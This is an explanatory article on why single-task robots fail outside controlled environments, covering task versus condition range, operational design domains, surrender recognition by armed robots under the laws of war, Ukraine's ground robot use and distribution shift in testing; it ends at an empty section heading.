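# Generalist and specialist robots: why single-task machines fail outside controlled environments

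## What do "generalist", "specialist" and "controlled environment" mean?

In robotics, a generalist is a person or machine that can do many different tasks and switch between them. A soldier, for example, can shoot, treat a casualty, accept a surrender and drive a vehicle, and may have to go from one to the next without warning. A specialist is a machine with one task, such as a welding robot. A controlled environment is a place whose objects, layout, lighting and people someone has arranged or limited to suit the robot. Specialists often fail outside controlled environments, but whether specialisation is to blame depends on two measures of a robot's range that people often treat as one.

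### Tasks and conditions

Robots can be measured by how many tasks they can do and by the range of conditions (places, light, weather, objects, people nearby) in which they can do each task. A robot can score high on either measure and low on the other, so there are four combinations.

| | One setting | Many settings |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | Factory welding arm | Robot vacuum cleaner, robotaxi |
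| **Many tasks** | Laboratory robot with many skills at one bench | Soldier |

The welding arm repeats one path over parts that always arrive in the same spot. A robot vacuum cleaner also has a single job, but it works in homes that its designers never visited. In 2009, Scientific American's *The Do-Anything Robot* grouped carpet-cleaning robots with those for soldiers and surgeons as machines designed specifically for the job. A robotaxi also has one task, driving, and does it on public roads. According to Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the self-driving company Waymo had by then driven over 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day for that task.

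*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with many tasks at one bench. The team tested three trained neural networks on 17 tasks, including tightening a water bottle and folding a dress, using a two-armed robot called ALOHA 2. Success at these tasks doesn't show how well a network would perform with a different tabletop or different light, so the team also altered the scenes and instructions in 68 ways and measured the networks' progress on those versions.

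The literature sometimes combines the two measures, range of tasks and range of conditions. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) ranks systems on a single scale. "Robustness" is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind, within one task or a small known set of tasks. "Flexibility" covers a broad category of tasks and environments, including situations the builders could not have foreseen, and "generality" covers the whole human range. Chollet's examples of flexibility are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a domestic robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. On a plain reading, each machine does one task under very many conditions. Moving up the scale adds both tasks and conditions, so the scale can't show whether extra tasks alone would help a robot outdoors.

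How many tasks a robot has also depends on where one draws the lines. Driving includes parking, merging and giving way to ambulances, and someone could count those separately. Gao and colleagues define a task formally as a triple:

τ = (p(s₀), ℓ, R)

Here p(s₀) is the distribution of starting situations, ℓ is the instruction in words, and R is a test that returns 1 if the robot succeeded and 0 if it failed. In practice, R is the more useful guide to whether a task is new, although strictly any change to the starting scene gives a new τ. If success still means the same thing and only the light, the table or the position of the bottle is different, the conditions have changed but the task has not. If the instruction goes from "pick bottle" to "rotate bottle", success means something else and the task is new. Replacing a carrot with a zucchini changes the picture, the instruction and the right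 movements all at once, so it could reasonably count as either new conditions or a new task.

Versatility and autonomy are easily confused with generality, but they are distinct from it. *Introduction to Robotics*, a US Army primer (Rose, 1991), gives the standard industrial definition of a robot as a programmable, "multi-functional" arm for "a variety of tasks". Even the welding arm is versatile by that definition, since an engineer can fit a spray gun and load another program to make it paint. A generalist in the sense used here can switch tasks without an engineer, as the soldier does. Rose also points out that an autonomous robot, one that works without supervision, "need not be a universal machine".

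### Two ways to fail

A specialist outside its setting can fail because someone needs a task it can't do, or because conditions have changed for the task it can do. Scharre described both limits in 2019 when he wrote that AI systems could not flexibly adapt to new tasks or environments on their own. The welding arm can't paint a part, even in a perfect workshop, because it has no program for painting. If the right part sits two centimetres to the left of the usual spot, the arm runs its welding program and welds in the wrong place.

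Scharre's clearest example of changed conditions is the first version of AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2016. It reportedly could not play well on any board size other than the 19-by-19 one used in its training, even though the task, playing Go, was the same.

The distinction matters because the two problems have different fixes. A robot that can't do a task needs a new skill and perhaps a new tool, while one that fails when conditions change needs more varied experience of the task or a more controlled environment. Teaching the welding arm to paint won't help it weld a part that is two centimetres out of place. This may not hold for robots that learn from data, since practising many tasks could conceivably make them more reliable at each one, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

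The distinction can be unclear in real deployments. Understanding AI (2026) describes a robot from the company Galbot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, which moved boxes from a shelf to a chute in about 40 seconds each. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company had to train the robot to pick up each new product the warehouse added. Each new box was close to a new task for the people training the robot, even though the job was the same from the warehouse operator's point of view.

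### Policies: programmed, demonstrated and instructed

A versatile arm usually becomes a specialist because of its policy, the program or trained network that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Researchers write a policy as π(a | o, ℓ), the probability of each action a given an observation o and, if the robot takes instructions, an instruction ℓ. Policies can be produced by several methods, and those produced by different methods fail in different ways when conditions change.

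The oldest is explicit programming, in which an engineer writes the behaviour down. Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning*, work through the simplest case, an arm that moves in a flat plane with two joints and two links of equal length l. If the joint angles are θ₁ and θ₂, the position of the hand is:

x = l cos θ₁ + l cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = l sin θ₁ + l sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

To reach a chosen point, the controller solves these equations backwards for the angles. To follow a path, it tracks a series of points that an expert set beforehand. The equations describe only the arm, not the part on the bench, so the weld lands correctly only if the part is where the expert assumed it would be. Capuano and colleagues therefore consider this kind of path-following a valid option in well-controlled, static places such as factories. Rose says more bluntly that when conditions differ from those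 expected, an explicitly programmed robot either fails or carries on unchanged.

Engineers can reduce this problem with feedback. The controller measures the gap between where the hand is and where it should be, then applies a correction proportional to that gap. This handles the arm's own errors, but handling an obstacle that moves through the workspace requires another sensor and another rule, and someone must have anticipated the obstacle.

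An explicitly programmed robot can still do more than one task. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must bring a red book from a table to a sofa. The engineer describes each action by the conditions it needs and the effects it has. Picking up the book, for instance, needs a free gripper and a book within reach, and afterwards the robot is holding the book. Planning software then searches for a chain of actions in which each one sets up the next. If the request also includes a vase, the planner reuses the same actions and nobody has to write a new procedure. This is a form of generality, but it is limited to the objects, skills and maps the planner has, and preparing those for each new place has traditionally taken a lot of engineering.

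Learning from demonstration replaces the written description with examples. For the same book, an expert guides the robot through the job repeatedly, often by teleoperation (controlling it from a distance), while a computer records the camera images and the robot's actions. Training then adjusts a network until it produces similar actions from similar images. Quartey stresses that the result is a mapping from situations to actions, not a recording of one sequence of movements. If the book lies a little to one side, a policy that keeps receiving fresh images can correct for it. How much variation the policy can handle depends on what the demonstrations covered. Its assumptions are harder to inspect than those in a written program because no one wrote them down. For example, if every demonstration took place under the same lamp, the policy may depend on that lighting.

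A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that also takes instructions in ordinary language. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that requires both visual observations and a natural-language instruction as input and directly generates control commands. This definition excludes systems in which a language model only selects from a set of ready-made skills. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing vision-language-action models, describes their control cycle. At each step, the model receives the current camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's body, and outputs a short sequence of actions, typically positions and orientations for the hand. The robot's control system calculates the joint movements, and the cycle repeats with new images.

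The breadth of these models comes from their training. Kawaharazuka and colleagues trace their development from RT-1, which learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks, to its successor RT-2. RT-2 started as a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and was then trained further on a mixture of internet material and RT-1's robot data. Most later models follow that recipe, since robot demonstrations are expensive to collect and internet data supplies knowledge of objects and words that the demonstrations lack. The 2026 survey *World Model for Robot Learning* divides learned robot policies into specialised ones and "generalist" vision-language-action models.

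The label "generalist" needs some care because broadly trained models are usually fine-tuned, meaning they are trained further on a small set of data for a particular task. Kawaharazuka and colleagues expect most practitioners to work this way. Understanding AI reports that the startup Physical Intelligence attempted 15 household-style challenges, such as opening doors and peeling an orange, and demonstrated 10 of them within about three and a half months. To teach the robot to turn a sock inside out, its researchers fine-tuned the model on 176 successful examples, around eight hours of data. Across the tasks the robot succeeded 52% of the time, and on almost all of them it took four to 10 times as long as a person. The starting model was trained as a generalist, but a copy fine-tuned on socks may in practice be a specialist, so a robot's label should depend on what the deployed version can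 do.

### What "controlled" covers

People control an environment to keep a policy's assumptions true. Each control replaces an ability that the robot would otherwise need. A jig or feeder holds each part in one place, so the fixed coordinates in a program stay correct. Under constant lighting, the same part produces the same camera image every time. Fences keep people out, so the robot does not have to detect them or predict where they will walk. On a level floor with known grip, wheels and legs behave as the engineers calculated.

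Gao and colleagues catalogue changes in conditions that a laboratory normally keeps fixed, including lighting, surface colour, stray objects, camera angle, the object's position and the height of the work surface. A camera cannot detect some of the changes, such as those in an object's weight or a surface's friction, but they can make a grasp fail even when the scene looks exactly as it did in training. Control is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the robot. A bench with loose objects on it is controlled enough for a policy that finds them by camera, but not for an arm that moves to fixed coordinates. Kerbs, lane markings and traffic rules give a city street a good deal of order, though they were not designed for robots.

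When engineers can't control a machine's surroundings, they can specify the conditions it is designed for, known as its operational design domain. The term comes from road vehicles. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it, following the engineering standard SAE J3016, as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day and the kind of traffic or road. ASAM, a standards body, gives the example of a motorway system whose domain is limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* describes a driverless vehicle confined to one defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

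A fence changes the surroundings to fit the machine, whereas an operational design domain restricts where and when the operator should use the machine. A robotaxi can therefore work on thousands of different streets and still have firm limits. The domain is unlimited only at level 5, the highest level of driving automation, according to the international specification in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. Level 5 removes only the limits on conditions, so a level 5 car could drive anywhere and still be unable to do other tasks, such as carrying a passenger's suitcase to the door.

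Defining a machine's operating conditions does little good if the machine behaves the same way outside them. The University of York's guidance on autonomous vehicles therefore requires the vehicle to detect when the defined conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions they first chose may have to narrow them.

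## What does the comparison with a soldier show?

People often explain the limits of military robots by saying that a robot can usually do only one of a soldier's tasks, so it will fail as soon as the situation requires another. This comparison relies on some unstated assumptions, which are easier to see in a single engagement.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a soldier drives to a forward position, comes under fire and shoots back. One of the enemy raises his hands. The soldier stops shooting, takes the man prisoner and dresses a wound in his leg. Now suppose the soldier is replaced by a robot that operates without human supervision and whose only task is to detect and engage targets. It has a camera, a gun, a neural network trained to find enemy fighters in images, and a program that aims and fires at whatever the network finds.

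Driving to the position is the easiest part of the soldier's job to do for the robot. The robot can't plan a route or steer around a crater, but somebody can bring it there on a truck.

When the shooting starts, the soldier takes cover, works out where the shots are coming from and warns the others. A hidden gunman doesn't appear in the robot's images, so the robot would need another sensor to locate the gunfire. It would also need wheels or legs and some rule for finding cover. Without these, it keeps scanning the same view while under fire.

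The robot's task is to return fire, but even at this its competence is narrower than it looks. Scharre distinguishes between recognising a rifle and judging whether the person holding it is a combatant. A farmer protecting livestock, an allied soldier or a police officer may carry a rifle. The soldier in this scenario has better evidence than the rifle, because the man is shooting at him. The robot could use that evidence only if its designers had given it a way to link a shot to the person who fired it.

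Then the man drops his rifle and raises his hands. Article 41 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on people who are hors de combat ("out of the fight"). This covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists nearly the same prohibition as Rule 47 in its study of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. Article 41 also protects people who "should be recognized" as hors de combat in the circumstances, so a weapon's inability to detect raised hands is unlikely to excuse the people who sent it.

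To obey this rule, the robot would have to distinguish a man who is surrendering from one who is fighting. Both may wear the same uniform in the same trench, and a man with a raised arm may be about to throw a grenade. The robot would also have to keep watching, since the man loses his protection if he picks up his rifle again. A network trained only to find enemy fighters has no output for surrender. It may well keep marking the man as a target, because he looks much the same as he did when he was fighting.

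Taking a soldier prisoner means searching him, getting him away from his weapon and escorting him out of the fighting. The captor needs hands to do this, and either a common language or clear gestures. The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to evacuate prisoners from the combat zone as soon as possible. If unusual conditions of combat make evacuation impossible, Article 41 of Additional Protocol I requires captors to release the prisoners and take all feasible precautions for their safety.

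Treating a wound again requires hands, as well as bandages and the ability to find the bleeding. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 obliges the warring parties to search for and collect the wounded without delay, particularly after an engagement, and to ensure that they receive adequate care. This includes the enemy's wounded, and only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one patient before another. Wounds also make it harder to recognize who is hors de combat, because an unconscious man lying beside his rifle has that status even though he has given no signal.

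The duties in this scenario differ in who can perform them and when. The warring party as a whole must collect the wounded and look after prisoners, so if a robot has no bandages for the man in the trench, the party can send a medic or a vehicle later. The ban on attacking him once he has surrendered applies at the moment of firing. Whoever or whatever controls the trigger has to recognise the surrender then, and a robot that can't do so may kill him.

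### The argument behind the comparison

Written out in full, the comparison makes three claims and draws a conclusion from them:

1. A deployment requires several tasks, in an order that nobody knows beforehand.
2. When the situation requires a different task, a single-task robot has no right action to take.
3. The robot can't tell that the situation requires a different task.

So the robot will either fail or do harm.

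The danger in the soldier scenario comes mostly from the robot's failure to detect that the situation has changed, and much less from its lack of skills. A robot that can tell it lacks the necessary skill may stop and wait, in which case the mission fails, but perhaps without much harm. A robot that can't detect the change carries on with the skill it has, which for an armed robot means shooting.

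### Does every deployment require several tasks?

A soldier on deployment clearly has to do many different tasks, but a robot may not, because a commander can choose missions that suit it. In *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that one ground robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with only light maintenance and a recharge every two days. If the account is right, a single-task robot did its job for six weeks in one of the least controlled environments there is.

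Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the same reporters that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry support. Both assessments could be correct, because blocking an advance may take only a gun in the right place, while holding ground also means searching buildings and dealing with the people in them.

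Heller's 2023 law journal article, *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, describes other weapons with narrow missions. The Russian Lancet drone circles a set area and then attacks a preselected target. Heller adds that nobody knows whether Lancets have ever worked fully autonomously, since a person normally supervises them. Navies have long used the Phalanx gun for automatic defence. An incoming missile can't surrender, so a gun that shoots only at missiles doesn't need to recognise surrender, which is the difficult part of the scenario.

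Even if a commander plans for a weapon to do a single task, the people it attacks decide whether and when to surrender. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whether it could be ethical to use autonomous weapons that can't reliably recognise surrender. He doesn't think this inability rules out using a weapon when the time between launch and impact is short, because the targets have little opportunity to surrender. Weapons that operate for long periods, or with a high degree of autonomy, are likely to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

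By this standard, a gun that guards a road for 45 days poses a much larger problem than a guided missile that flies for a few seconds. The gun's task doesn't change, but many people may try to surrender to it over those six weeks. If it had worked without supervision, it would have been the kind of weapon Sparrow worries about.

In March 2009, the U.S. Army's *Robotics Strategy White Paper* assessed whether a robot could do, or assist with, each of 32 separate tasks that soldiers perform. Two Army organisations, one responsible for training and doctrine and the other for vehicle research, made the assessment with the help of more than three dozen robotics specialists. They judged each task by its complexity, the maturity of the technology, and the likely cost and time of building a prototype.

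The white paper grouped its results under logistics, security, engineering, medical work and maintenance, with no separate heading for fighting. The Army thought robots were most promising for routine work, such as surveillance of bases, or dangerous work, such as finding and neutralising improvised bombs. Over the previous year, US forces had used about 3,000 ground robots to support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, most commonly for bomb disposal, and people controlled all of them remotely.

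That judgement is now historical, but its account of what limited autonomy is still useful. Besides mechanical reliability, the Army named complexity (many interrelated sub-tasks) and variety (unpredictable and changing conditions). These correspond closely to the two measures of a robot's range, tasks and conditions. The Army expected people to go on controlling the machines until sensing and decision-making software could cope with both.

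### Can someone else supply the missing skill?

The soldier scenario puts one robot alone in a trench, which isn't how armies normally use people or machines. Army planners expected to divide tasks among several machines. The 2009 white paper listed four ground vehicles planned for the Army's future brigades: a small general vehicle, an armed one for assaults, one for transport and one for dealing with mines.

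Human units work in a similar way. A medic, a driver and a machine-gunner have different training, and being unable to perform surgery doesn't make the machine-gunner a failure. If someone near him needs a surgeon, somebody arranges transport to one.

An incident near Vovchansk, in Ukraine's Kharkiv region, followed the same pattern. Verkkouutiset's *Venäläisten rynnäkköryhmä antautui droonille*, a Finnish news report, says, citing Ukraine's 429th Unmanned Systems Brigade, that a bomber drone found a group of Russian soldiers in a shelter and dropped an explosive on them. One came out with his hands up, and three more followed. A drone from another unit then led the four men to Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took them in. The bomber could not take prisoners by itself, but its human crew, the second drone and the infantry could do so together.

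This weakens the claim that a single-task robot has no right action to take, because the robot can hand the problem over if help is available in time. But a remote operator needs a working radio link, which the enemy may jam, and infantry may be hours away.

Stopping is also a right action, and it requires far fewer abilities than a soldier has. An army must require a machine-gunner to recognise surrender and cease fire, even if it excuses him from surgery. Designers could require the same of a robot, even if it had no means of searching a surrendering man or taking him anywhere. That would meet the most urgent legal duty without making the robot a generalist.

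The man would still be in danger. A Ukrainian officer quoted in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) said that Russian forces try to kill their own soldiers when they see them surrendering. That is one side's accusation, but anyone standing in the open between two armies is at risk. A robot that only stops firing leaves him there until someone else arrives.

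### Would the robot know when to stop?

An image-recognition network scores an image on the categories its designers chose. If "enemy fighter" is one of them and "person surrendering" is not, a man with his hands up still receives a score for "enemy fighter", and the scores can't show that the right category is missing.

A monitor that checks whether the robot is still within its operational design domain wouldn't detect a surrender either. A surrender changes what the robot is required to do, but the weather, light and terrain may be the same as they were a second earlier, when shooting was lawful. The robot will recognize the surrender only if its designers anticipated that case and built something to detect it.

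Designers could probably make a robot recognize the clearest cases of surrender, since a camera can see raised hands and a rifle on the ground. But some people surrender by waving a cloth or calling out from a cellar, and a badly wounded man may not be able to raise his arms. Others pretend to surrender in order to attack, which Additional Protocol I prohibits as perfidy. The designers would have to decide how much evidence of surrender is enough to make the robot hold its fire. The more they require, the harder the robot will be to fool, but the more likely it will be to kill someone who has surrendered.

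A robot has an advantage in this trade because an army loses only equipment if the robot waits too long, whereas a soldier who does so may die. Designers could therefore let the robot wait in doubtful cases, at least when no friendly troops depend on it for protection. Some soldiers also want more ground robots because the machines could save lives. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian robot unit, told Kottasová and colleagues that "robots do not bleed". But he was unsure that fully autonomous machines belonged on the battlefield, and asked how anyone could be certain that they would tell friend from foe. He thought a human must always make the final decision.

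Soldiers also misjudge these situations. Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal human who sees accurately, reasons well, controls anger and fear, and reliably acts as intended. He cites decades of psychological research on how bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially in combat. *Beyond the Ban* (2022), which he wrote earlier with the legal scholar Lena Trabucco, compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can comply with the law of war. Heller believes that complying with that law takes less human understanding than critics assume, and that machines will eventually comply better than soldiers do.

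Heller is right that robots should be compared with real soldiers, not perfect ones, since a frightened soldier may shoot a man who is surrendering. But this comparison barely helps to defend the robot in the trench. Soldiers understand surrender, even if they sometimes misjudge it, while a robot built only to detect and engage targets has no concept of surrender and can spare the man only by accident. Heller predicts that better machines than this one will outperform soldiers, but whether they will is still uncertain.

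Heller's argument also bears on who is at fault, because he holds that people make the decision to kill and an autonomous weapon carries out the targeting rules they set before activating it. He notes that even Sparrow, a firm critic of these weapons, concedes that people made the decision. If a commander sends a gun that can't recognise surrender to a place where people are likely to surrender, the main error is sending it there.

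### What Ukraine's ground robots do

The war in Ukraine has produced much more evidence than the US Army had in 2009. Ukraine's Defence Ministry publishes monthly totals of missions by unmanned ground vehicles. The ministry's figures for January to August 2026 in the table come from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, and the October figure comes from Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026).

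| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,664 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |

The October total was more than four times January's. The Ministry described the October missions as logistics and evacuation, according to EFE's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026). The Kyiv Independent reports that most were simple supply runs. Small attack drones have made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles to deliver supplies or collect the wounded as they did earlier in the war.

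All of these numbers come from one government's own records. Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can exchange the points for equipment, so they have a reason to report every success but no comparable reason to report a failure. The totals are good evidence that Ukraine uses ground robots far more than it did in January, but they don't measure how often the robots fail.

Combat is a small part of the work ground robots do in Ukraine. UNITED24 Media says that Ukrainian soldiers have carried out dozens of assault missions with them, compared with more than 111,000 missions of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026. For an assault, the crew fits a turret to the vehicle and operates it remotely. The Kyiv Independent also lists reconnaissance, laying and clearing mines, and launching drones among the robots' uses.

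A vehicle that carries water one day and a machine gun the next is versatile in the way an industrial arm is. People change its equipment between missions, and during a mission an operator deals with whatever comes up. The figures therefore support the view that a machine can be very useful at the front doing one task at a time, but not that it can do so without a person, because on most accounts a person was in control.

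### Who controlled the robots that took prisoners?

In the earliest case that Kottasová and colleagues describe, from the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and aerial drones whose pilot sat miles from the front line. Zinkevych, whose unit carried out the operation, said it was the first time that robots and drones had stormed an enemy position and taken prisoners without infantry, a claim the reporters called hard to corroborate. A person still watched the two men surrender and gave the orders they followed.

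Press.lv's *Зеленский* (2026) relays another claim, which comes closer to the robot in the scenario. The Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid says that its Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russian soldiers in January 2026, and that it uses artificial intelligence to detect, lock on to and track targets. The report does not list recognising surrender among the robot's functions, and it says that people currently control Ukraine's ground robots from a safe distance. If so, the software found and followed the men, and a person probably recognised that they were surrendering.

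In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that unmanned systems alone had captured an enemy position for the first time in the war. Press.lv quotes him as saying that the occupiers surrendered and Ukraine used no infantry and suffered no losses. Zinkevych had already claimed that such a capture took place the previous summer. Zelensky may have been referring to that operation, or one of the two claims to be first may be wrong.

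In the autumn, Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, reported a much larger number. Kyiv claimed that an operation with robots and explosive-laden armoured vehicles had led to the capture of more than 250 Russians. This was Operation Vivaldi, an offensive by the Third Army Corps in the Donetsk region. Ukrainian accounts differ on how long the captures took. NV attributes all of them to the operation's third phase, while a corps statement in Interfax-Ukraine's *Third Army Corps releases testimonies of Russians captured during operation Vivaldi* spreads them over all three. The Slovenian outlet 24ur reports in *Vivaldi prinesel preobrat na fronti* that CNN could not independently verify the surrender claims or the video of the prisoners.

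Most accounts of the operation describe remote control. According to 24ur, aerial drones dropped heavily armed ground robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, and operators controlled them from command centres deep in Ukrainian-held territory. Кравцев, in *ВСУ провели необычную операцию в тылу россиян*, cites a report in the British newspaper The Telegraph that operators directed the robots, some carrying explosives and others machine guns. ТСН's *Україна взяла в полон 250 росіян*, which also draws on The Telegraph, says that crews steered the explosive-laden vehicles over Starlink satellite internet or the 4G mobile network.

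UNN's *Ukraine used combat robots against the Russian army in Donbas* (2026) conflicts with these reports. Citing the Third Army Corps, it says that the dropped robots "moved independently" and searched for targets. This could mean that software guided them, or only that they drove under their own power after the drones released them. Remote control has more support, but the accounts are not all independent, since several repeat the same few statements from the corps, CNN and The Telegraph. Some robots may also have had automatic functions that none of these reports mention.

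Lieutenant Colonel Petro Horbatenko, the corps' chief of staff, told NV that the Russians surrendered because they were surrounded and had run out of food and water. Whole units came out with their officers, apparently on their commanders' orders. In the video the corps released, prisoners also described hunger, exhaustion and threats from their own commanders. They were speaking in captivity, but their account agrees with Horbatenko's. The robots attacked from a direction the Russians didn't expect and may well have added to the pressure, but they didn't cause the surrenders by themselves.

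Soldiers carried out the later steps of the scenario. Infantry moved forward to occupy the positions the robots had attacked, according to Кравцев. Censor.NET's *During Operation ’Vivaldi’, 3rd Army Corps fighters cleared settlements* describes body-camera footage of assault groups getting out of armoured vehicles and driving Russian troops from houses, dugouts and cellars. A Ukrainian soldier tells the Russians that they are surrounded and should surrender, and some lay down their arms. The soldiers then had to move their prisoners out of the combat zone while Russian drones attacked both groups.

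## Why does a passed test not carry over to the field?

A robot can pass every test its builders give it and then do badly at the same task in the field, even if no single situation is harder for it there. Its score is an average, so the score falls when the kinds of situation it handles poorly come up more often than they did in testing.

### The score as an average

Let s stand for a situation, meaning the objects, light, weather, people and everything else that affects one attempt at the task. Let e(s) be the probability that the robot fails in that situation, and P(s) the share of test attempts that involve it. The robot's expected error in the test is:

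R(P) = Σ P(s) e(s)

The sum runs over all situations and becomes an integral if they vary continuously. In the field, the same situations come up with different frequencies Q(s), and the expected error is:

R(Q) = Σ Q(s) e(s)

The term e(s) describes all of the robot's abilities, and it is the same in both formulas. Only the weights differ, and that difference is a distribution shift.

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds 98% of the time in ordinary conditions but 40% of the time in heavy rain, which is rare where its builders test it.

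| | Share of attempts in heavy rain | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 1% | 0.99 × 98% + 0.01 × 40% = 97.4% |
| Field | 30% | 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 40% = 80.6% |

The same robot's failure rate rises from 2.6% in the test to 19.4% in the field. Rain is 29 percentage points more common in the field, and the robot fails 58 points more often in rain than without it. Multiplying these two differences gives the increase of 16.8 points.

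Testers who knew the success rate in each condition could predict the field result by weighting each rate by how often that condition occurs in the field. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture notes *distribution shift* reweight by multiplying each case by the ratio of its frequency in one distribution to its frequency in the other. But the test may be too small to measure the success rates. If 1% of attempts take place in rain, 300 trials include about three in rain, far too few to tell a 40% success rate from a 70% one.

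Reweighting fails for conditions that were absent from the test, because their test frequency is zero and the ratio is undefined. Suppose that one field attempt in ten involves a flooded path, which the builders never tried, and that the other nine are split between dry weather and rain as before. The robot may succeed on every flooded path or on none, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 72.5% to 82.5%, and the test score can't narrow that range.

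Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a trained network may do badly on inputs that were rare in its training data, even if the data in the field has exactly the same distribution. They add that researchers have no generally agreed definition of "out of distribution" data.

### Three kinds of shift

A robot's sensors pick up only part of a situation. Researchers write x for what the model receives, such as a camera image, and y for the correct output. They classify shifts by which part of the relationship between x and y has changed.

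In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between each input and its correct output, p(y | x), stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. A power line looks different after dark, but the correct label is still "power line". A model that already gave the best possible answer for every image would cope, but *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that any lesser model may do worse after a covariate shift. Real networks fall short of that ideal because they tend to be accurate only on the kinds of image that were plentiful in training.

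In a label shift, the frequency of each outcome, p(y), changes, but what each outcome looks like, p(x | y), does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. People look the same there, but an unclear image is more likely to show one. Suppose a dim shape appears in half of all images that contain a pedestrian and in 5% of those that don't. If 5% of images contain a pedestrian, Bayes' theorem puts the probability that the shape is a person at about 34%. If 30% of images do, the probability is about 81%. A detector with the first country's frequencies built in will dismiss shapes that are probably people in the second.

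In a concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes, so p(y | x) changes. A drone may use a learned model to predict how it will move after each motor command. As the motors wear out, the same command in the same position produces a different movement, and Sinha and colleagues warn that the model's predictions can become dangerously inaccurate. A ceasefire would change overnight how an armed robot should respond to the same image of an armed man. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that doctors once labelled bacterial pneumonia but might label COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020.

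Engineers can correct a label shift fairly easily if they know the new label frequencies, because they can put them into Bayes' theorem without retraining anything. A covariate shift shows up in the images, where a monitor can look for it. A concept shift may leave no trace in the input, and *Shift Happens* describes it as generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between input and output has changed in an unknown way. A real deployment can combine all three. For example, a robot that moves from a laboratory to a farm may get darker images, encounter more animals and drive on softer ground.

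### What a clean record proves

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. A robot with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of succeeding n times in a row, and setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. For 300 clean trials the limit is about 1%, since a robot that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300.

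Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) say in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that published evaluations typically use fewer than 15 trials per task, far short of 300, because each trial takes time on real hardware. Even 15 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 18%. Liao and colleagues also criticise these evaluations for varying only a few conditions, which can hide serious failures and make reported performance too high.

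The limit of 3/n applies only if situations arise in the field as they did in the test. It also requires independent trials, which are harder to arrange than they sound. Lifting the same bottle from the same table 300 times in one afternoon is close to repeating a single situation, and gives little information about other bottles or tables.

Testers can apply the rule to each condition separately, using only the trials in that condition. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same practice for patients of a particular age or sex. If a robot completes 300 trials without a failure, the limit on its overall failure rate is 1%, but if only 30 of those trials took place at night, the limit for night is about 10%. If only three took place in rain, a robot that fails in rain 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all three.

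More testing helps, but it can't cover everything. The International Committee of the Red Cross report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), on human control of weapons, points out that testers can't try every possible input, or even know what percentage of the possible outputs they have tested. For self-driving cars, collecting enough rare cases may take millions or billions of kilometres. Simulation is cheaper, but its designers have to know which situations are critical and recreate them accurately. A situation nobody thought of will be missing from both the simulator and the road test.

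### A limit on the error in a new place

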